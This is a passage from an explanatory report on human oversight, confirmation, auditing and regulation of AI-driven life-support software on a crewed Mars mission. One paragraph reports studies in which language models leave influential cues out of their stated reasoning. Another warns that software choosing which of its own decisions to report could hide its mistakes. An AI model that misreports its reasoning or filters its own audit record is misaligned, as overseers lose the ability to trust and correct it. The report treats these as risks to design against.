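Confirmation reduces the number of mistakes here only if c is more than 19 times r, or more than 99 times r for a model that is wrong 1% of the time. A more accurate model is therefore harder to improve on, which is Bainbridge's problem again. These thresholds assume that both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. If rejecting good advice only causes a delay and does a tenth as much harm as accepting bad advice, c needs to be only about twice r at the 5% error rate.

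Besides giving a second diagnosis, a crew member can warn that a colleague has her hands inside the equipment the software is about to start. That alone makes it worth asking the crew to confirm the action when there is time.

### What astronauts want

For *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*, Anderson (2026) asked astronauts and analog astronauts (people who take part in simulated missions on Earth) how much control they would give to AI. She sent the survey to 123 people at NASA in 2025. Twenty-seven began it and 25 finished. Of those who began, 17 were analog astronauts and 8 had flown in space.

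None of the respondents preferred fully autonomous AI, and nearly all wanted a human to be able to override the AI at all times. Most favoured an assistant that carries out commands under supervision. The four scenarios included routine life support, a failed carbon dioxide scrubber with a working backup, and an air leak from a micrometeorite hole. As the danger increased, respondents insisted more strongly on near-perfect reliability.

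Anderson gives a margin of error of ±17.6 percentage points, but that assumes a random sample. These people chose to respond, and those with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to. None of the 27 preferred full autonomy, but even a random sample of that size could give this result if about one in ten of the whole group preferred it.

The survey is good evidence that a crew would resent a system it could not overrule. But it measures preferences, so it can't show whether respondents would use an override well. Someone who wants an override might well still prefer to let the software act first, for example when there is a leak at night.

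### When the override is the hazard

At Three Mile Island, the automatic system correctly started emergency pumps to replace lost water, but the operators believed that the reactor had too much water and cut the flow. About half of the core melted.

The 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, is closer to the problem of a delayed link. The automatic warning system on a Russian airliner told its pilots to climb, but an air traffic controller who could not see that advice told them to descend. The pilots followed the controller. The other aircraft also descended, as its own system advised, and 71 people died in the collision. International rules now make clear that pilots should follow the onboard system in such a conflict. A Mars crew needs a similar rule for when Earth contradicts the onboard software, because an instruction from Earth may be based on readings that are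 40 minutes old when it arrives.

In the 737 MAX accidents, by contrast, the pilots needed to overrule the software. Removing the override would prevent mistakes like the one at Three Mile Island, but it would also leave the crew unable to correct faulty software. A better solution is to limit the harm a mistaken override can do. Suppose the oxygen monitor has closed the shut-off valve, the level has fallen to 22 kPa, and an astronaut reopens the valve because she thinks it closed by mistake. If the main valve is still stuck open, oxygen rises by 0.092 kPa a minute. An override that expires after ten minutes unless she renews it would let the level reach only 22.9 kPa, below the 23.5 kPa at which the monitor acts.

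### Making the check worth having

The experiments by Dutta and colleagues support showing the crew the evidence for each possible cause, with a numerical likelihood. For the stuck valve, a useful display would show the measured airflow and motor current beside the diagnosis, because an astronaut cannot check the diagnosis from a failure message alone.

The display should also show how much time remains. For the small hole, it would show the earlier estimate of 26 minutes, based on the initial rate of pressure loss. The crew could then tell whether it has ten minutes to spend on a second opinion. The argument for such a display is based on this arithmetic, not on an experiment.

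A second opinion is valuable only if it comes from a different source. *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment* (Dutta, 2022) gives the example of readings that could mean either a clogged filter or a faulty sensor. A newer version of Daphne-AT would ask an astronaut to look at the filter, then combine what she saw with the sensor data. HERA's one-page chart is another source, and the crew could still use it if the assistant failed. *Integrating Human-In-The-Loop AI to Tackle Space Communication Delay Challenges* (Mavrakis, Law and Shum) suggests that astronauts could try out options in a digital copy of the spacecraft. This would help them foresee side effects, but if the copy and the assistant used the same faulty model of the equipment, their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right.

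Crews also need to practise during the voyage. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short time in each shift or, where that is impractical, train on a simulator. Oxygen pressure changes slowly enough for crews to practise on the real equipment. With the valve closed, four people lower it by only about 0.4 kPa in four hours, and the monitor can stay on throughout. If the four took turns, one session a month would give each of them nine sessions in three years. Practising for a leak with real air is too dangerous, so crews would need a simulator, including some exercises in which the assistant is wrong.

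### When nobody answers

If a human must confirm every action, the system also needs a rule for what to do when no one responds. Some high-flying light aircraft have an autopilot that prompts the pilot to respond if the controls have not been touched for a while. If there is no response, the autopilot descends to thicker air in case the pilot is short of oxygen. A spacecraft does not have that option, so designers have to choose a default for each request for confirmation that might go unanswered.

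Suppose the carbon dioxide remover fails when the cabin is at 2 mmHg, and software detects this after 10 minutes. It asks permission to start a spare unit, which would mean pausing an experiment to free up power. The cabin reaches 3 mmHg 83 minutes after the failure. If the spare needs 20 minutes to take effect and designers want a margin of 10, the software has to start it after 53 minutes. The crew therefore has 43 minutes to answer. The other deadlines in this table are equally illustrative:

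| Request | Time to answer | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Start the spare carbon dioxide remover | 43 minutes | Start it |
| Switch to a fixed oxygen flow because two sensors disagree | 10 minutes | Switch |
| Vent 60 kg of air from a burning, empty module | 5 minutes | Keep the air, with the hatch shut and the fans off |
| Give up a damaged module for good | No limit | Leave it sealed |

The defaults favour actions that the crew can undo. Not venting the burning module could be the wrong choice, but venting on a false smoke alarm would waste air that the ship can't replace. An astronaut who needs more time to finish her checks could press a button to extend the first deadline by ten minutes, but only once, so that she can't postpone it indefinitely.

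The crew may not respond because the alarm has failed, so the software should sound a second alarm through separate equipment before the deadline. If the deadline passes without a response, the software should take only the default action that people approved beforehand. Then, if a broken loudspeaker kept the crew from starting the spare remover, the worst result of the default action is a spoiled experiment.

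## Auditing decisions after contact returns

If the crew sleeps through an alarm, people on Earth may be the first to examine what the software did about it. They can't change that decision, but they can change later ones by correcting a rule, withdrawing a permission or sending new software. To do so, they need a record that lets them reconstruct the decision.

### The record of one decision

Eurasia Review proposes that a spacecraft's records link each autonomous choice to the rule, sensor data, software version and resources that justified it. An investigator would also want to know what else the software could have done and whether its action worked.

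Suppose that at 02:12 a hole of one square centimetre opens in an empty module of the 100 cubic metre cabin from the earlier examples, while all four astronauts are asleep in the other module. The record might look like this (the figures in this and the following examples are illustrative):

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Sensor values at 02:14 | 98.6, 98.7 and 101.0 kPa; air flowing through the hatch towards module B |
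| Estimated state | Hole of about 1 cm² in module B; nobody inside; third pressure sensor faulty |
| Version | Control software 3.2, rule table 7 |
| Alternatives | Wake the crew and wait; hold the pressure with stored air, which reaches the protected reserve in 28 minutes |
| Authority used | Permission to isolate an empty module, valid until day 30, with the names of those who approved it |
| Action | Shut the hatch and the ventilation valve |
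| Result | Both measured shut; ten minutes later, crew's module steady at 98 kPa, module B at 77 kPa |

The log needs separate entries for each action and its result, because a command to shut a valve does not prove that it shut. At Three Mile Island, a panel light showed only that a relief valve had been signaled to close, and operators did not realize it was stuck open. When the software rejects one sensor's reading because two others disagree with it, the log also has to keep the rejected reading, in case it was right.

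The software should record when it acted, when it came close to acting, and when the crew overruled it. A log of its actions alone would omit some of the most useful events. If the pressure dropped by 1 kPa and then recovered, for example, the software might do nothing, but engineers would still want to study the near miss.

With the inputs and the version number, engineers can replay the decision on an identical computer on Earth. If the replay does not produce the same decision to seal the module, either the record is incomplete or the software on the ship differs from the copy on Earth. Engineers can also change one input at a time to find out which readings the decision depended on.

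A language model could add a plain-language explanation, but that would not prove why it acted. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by examples in which the correct answer was always "A". This pattern swayed the models' answers, but they consistently left it out of their written reasoning. In a similar test in 2025, Anthropic slipped hints into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but a reader still can't tell from the wording whether an explanation is true or merely plausible.

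Engineers can still use the model's explanation to decide what to test. If its stated reason for sealing a module was falling pressure, they can replay the decision with steady pressure. If the model seals the module again, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

### Keeping the record and sending it home

Airliners carry recorders built to survive a crash, but investigators can lose a recording even when there is no crash. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound. Nobody stopped it in time after the landing, so it recorded over the event. A Mars ship should keep each decision record until Earth confirms it has a copy, and store duplicates in separate modules in case of fire.

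The recorder should take readings directly from the sensors, and the control software should be unable to erase them. To make later changes detectable, the recorder can add a short code to each record, computed from that record's contents and the previous record's code. Anyone who alters an old record then has to change every later code too. If Earth already has the latest code, which is only 32 bytes long, the changed code won't match it. But this method can't detect entries that were false when written or that the software never wrote.

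After a two-week solar conjunction, the ship may have far more data than it can send quickly. Suppose it records 1,000 sensors once a second, at two bytes per reading, and a damaged antenna limits the link to 10 kilobits per second. Two weeks of readings would take 22 days to send, and new readings would accumulate faster than the link could carry them. But a five-kilobyte summary of the ship's state would take four seconds, and 200 decision records of five kilobytes each would take about 13 minutes.

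The ship should send the summary first, because engineers on Earth need it before they send any command. It should then report irreversible actions and those that still affect the cabin, followed by near misses and rejected commands. It can send detailed readings when engineers ask for them.

Badger expects future spacecraft to store, prioritise and analyse more data without human involvement. Software that chose which of its own decisions to report could leave its mistakes out of an audit. People should therefore set the order of transmission before launch, and people on Earth should also request a random sample of the remaining records.

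### A command that arrives too late

Two days after the leak, the crew has patched the hole and refilled module B. The hatch and the ventilation valve are still shut, and controllers on Earth want to restart the airflow between the modules. The one-way delay is 20 minutes.

| Time | On the ship | On Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 12:10 | Patch holds; both modules at 101 kPa | |
| 12:30 | Patch still holds | The 12:10 reading arrives; controllers send "reopen the valve" |
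| 12:35 | Patch fails | |
| 12:37 | Software changes module B's status to "leaking" | |
| 12:50 | Command arrives; module B at 71 kPa | The 12:30 reading arrives and shows a sound patch |
| 12:55 | | First sign that the patch has failed |
| 13:10 | | Earth learns what the ship did with the command |

If the valve opened at 12:50, the crew's module would lose about 9 kg of air to module B, and both would settle at around 86 kPa. If nobody shut the valve again, 17 minutes later both modules would be down to 70 kPa.

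To prevent this, controllers can add a precondition to the command, such as opening the valve only if the pressures in the two modules differ by less than 2 kPa. At 12:50 the difference is 30 kPa, so the software rejects the command. But module B loses only 2.4 kPa in the first minute after the patch fails, so a command that arrived within the first 50 seconds would still open the valve. The software would then need permission to shut it without waiting for approval from Earth.

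A version check compares the situation the controllers knew about with the current one. The ship numbers each state of the two modules, say 41 at 12:10, and the controllers include that number in their command. When the software changes module B's status at 12:37, the number becomes 42, and the command for state 41 is no longer valid. This protects against changes that nobody wrote a precondition for.

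The number must count only changes that matter to this valve, not every change on the ship. The command arrives 40 minutes after the reading it is based on. If the number counts every change, and one occurs every 20 minutes on average, 86% of commands will be out of date on arrival. If it counts only changes that matter to the valve, and those occur every two days on average, the share drops to 1.4%. A similar check should compare rule versions, so that the ship doesn't apply a command written for rule table 7 under table 8.

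An expiry time of 12:55 would not stop this command, which arrives at 12:50 as planned. The expiry time would help if an antenna fault held the command back until 15:00. By then, the crew might have patched the hole again and equalised the pressure to test the repair. The precondition would be met, but opening the valve could ruin the test.

The communications network can't make these checks for the ship. *Bundle Protocol Version 7* (Burleigh, Fall and Birrane, 2022) specifies how to send data across links with long delays and interruptions. Nodes along the route can store a message, called a "bundle", until they can pass it on. The sender sets each bundle's lifetime, after which the nodes delete it. Checksums detect accidental damage, and a separate security extension lets the receiver verify the source.

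The 12:50 command could pass all these tests because it is intact, comes from the right people, and is within its bundle's lifetime. Eurasia Review points out that none of this proves the command suits the spacecraft's current state. The bundle's lifetime also offers no protection after delivery, when the command may wait in an onboard queue. The command therefore needs its own expiry time, which the control software checks just before acting.

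The protocol also does not guarantee delivery. A node can report delivery, but Burleigh and colleagues require these reports to be off by default because they could flood the network. A report also shows only that the message reached the receiving application, not that the application processed it. Controllers need a response from the control software itself, such as "rejected at 12:50: state 42, expected 41".

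State reconciliation applies the same idea to the whole ship. Before new commands take effect, both sides compare what the spacecraft did with what controllers on Earth believe it did. According to Eurasia Review, they should establish which commands the spacecraft executed or rejected, which permissions expired, what configuration is active, and whether old instructions conflict with newer local actions. After a blackout, the ship would hold any old commands that affect life support, send its summary, and wait for controllers to confirm or cancel them. This exchange takes at least 40 minutes at this distance.

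### Correcting the software during the voyage

A mistaken correction can do more damage than the mismatch it was meant to fix, as happened on Mars Global Surveyor, an orbiter that had worked for ten years. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007) traces the orbiter's loss to September 2005, when controllers updated an antenna setting in two redundant control systems and entered it with slightly different precision in each. The difference had no practical effect, but a later readout showed that the two memories did not match.

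In June 2006, controllers sent a correction to the wrong memory addresses. It disabled the limits on the solar panels' movement and corrupted the direction in which the antenna would point in an emergency. The errors had no visible effect until five months later, when a routine command drove a panel against its stop. The fault protection software classified the panel as stuck and turned the spacecraft so that a battery was exposed to the Sun. The battery overheated, and the software wrongly classified this as overcharging and stopped charging it. The other battery could not carry the load alone. Power probably ran out within 12 hours, while the antenna pointed away from Earth.

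The team had followed its procedures. According to NASA's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss*, the review board planned to recommend more thorough reviews of non-routine changes to stored data before upload. Comparing the whole memory with its intended contents after the upload might also have caught the mistake. For life support, that comparison should include emergency settings, because a wrong setting may have no effect until the crew depends on it.

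Corrections to life support software need a slower process than commands do. Suppose a valve in the carbon dioxide unit sticks halfway, and an astronaut notices before the learned detector does. Nobody is harmed, but the near miss reveals a weakness in the detector. Engineers reproduce the fault on a replica of the unit on Earth, retrain the detector and test the new version. After the ship receives it, the new version runs alongside the old one for a month in shadow mode, which means that only the old version can warn the crew. If the results are good, the crew activates the new version and keeps the old one in protected memory.

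The ship and crew must be able to restore the old version without help from Earth. The ship should do this automatically if the new version stops running, and the crew should be able to do it if false alarms multiply. They should also restore the old settings, since a threshold chosen for the new detector could make the old one miss failures. Engineers should test this process on the replica and avoid activating an update just before a solar conjunction.

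Even a well-tested update can invalidate evidence that engineers gathered before launch. Proofs about the old network do not apply to the retrained one. Engineers can repeat the test on 299 withheld failures, but if the new network misses three and they adjust it until it misses none, they have used the test to choose the network. The 299 successes then no longer support the claim that the network catches 99% of failures.

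A small change to one component can make an unchanged one inadequate. The oxygen monitor described earlier acts at 23.5 kPa because the shut-off valve takes two minutes to stop the flow. If an update to the valve's software increases that to five minutes, the true oxygen level could reach 24.3 kPa, above the 24 kPa ceiling. The monitor would still match its specification, but the safety case would rely on an outdated shut-off time. Engineers therefore have to identify which safety claims depend on the changed part and gather new evidence for each.

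### Who reviews the decision

An internal NASA board examined the loss of Mars Global Surveyor and criticised NASA's own procedures, so an internal review can be candid. But people who approved a rule have an interest in finding that it worked.

Aviation separates accident investigation from aircraft certification. Under international rules, investigators must be independent, and their aim is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. The US National Transportation Safety Board can therefore criticise the FAA, which certifies aircraft, as it did over the assumptions used in certifying the 737 MAX.

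A 2005 US law requires an independent commission when a government spacecraft carrying people is lost or a member of its crew dies. An audit during the voyage would mostly deal with near misses, which do not trigger such a commission. An outside panel could review a sample of them, including some the mission team considered unimportant.

NASA also has a separate line of approval for technical decisions. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing seven astronauts, the investigation board recommended an independent authority over technical requirements and any exceptions to them. NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health and medicine. The projects they oversee do not fund them, and they can take disagreements to higher management. If a project wanted to activate a life support update quickly, they could insist on further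 tests first. They are still part of NASA, so they do not replace an outside investigation.

### Who answers for it

A decision record can identify the rule that the software applied and the people who approved that rule. Responsibility rests with people rather than the software. It may lie with the engineer who calculated a limit, the manager who accepted the remaining risk, or a commander who changed the limit in flight.

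Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes states internationally responsible for their national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. The state must also authorise and continually supervise a company's activities. The United States would therefore be directly responsible for a NASA ship and would have to supervise an American company's ship.

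Eurasia Review argues that Article VI requires neither a particular design for autonomy nor continuous control from Earth. On that reading, a government could approve the limits before launch and inspect the records during the voyage. But supervision would mean little if the government could not make the company correct problems found in the records. States put these duties into national law. In a draft of the planned EU Space Act, the Council of the European Union (2025) counted 13 member states with laws on space activities.

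*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text from July 2026, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use, including by overriding it or halting it in a safe state. An audit weeks later would not meet that requirement. But the oversight measures may vary with the risk, the level of autonomy and the context, so a crew with a working override might meet the requirement even when Earth could not intervene. The safe state would be harder to provide, because a cabin stays safe for only a limited time after its life support is halted.

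Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. A system can fall into that class in two ways, one of which is through the uses listed in *Annex III*, such as recruitment, credit scoring and safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The list does not include spacecraft or their life support, and the entry on supply concerns critical infrastructure, a term that would not easily describe a spacecraft's oxygen tank.

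According to European Commission guidance, an AI system is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product requires an independent conformity assessment. The guidance's examples include AI that monitors gas concentrations and commands a shutdown, and AI that predicts runaway pressure. Those functions closely resemble life support, but the product must still fall under one of the listed product laws. The EU's pressure equipment law excludes rockets, aircraft and equipment made specifically for them, so it is unlikely to cover a spacecraft's tanks.

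The EU AI Act's *Annex I* lists the law on medical devices. A ventilator with a learned controller could therefore be subject to Article 14 when its maker sells it in the EU, even if a customer later takes it into space. Civil aviation security is in a separate part of the list, and Article 14 does not apply directly to products in that part under the Act's *Article 2*.

Article 2 also limits who is bound. It covers organisations in the EU that use AI, but covers users elsewhere only if the system's output is used in the EU, which would be hard to argue when that output controls a valve on a spacecraft bound for Mars. Systems solely for military use or scientific research are exempt. A life support system on a European company's crewed ship might not qualify for the research exemption, because it would also be there to keep the crew alive.

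As it stands, Article 14 of the EU AI Act probably does not cover a spacecraft's life support as a whole, though it could cover individual products on board. It takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Both dates are more than a decade before the 2039 departures that McBrayer and colleagues studied, so lawmakers have time to write rules for spacecraft.
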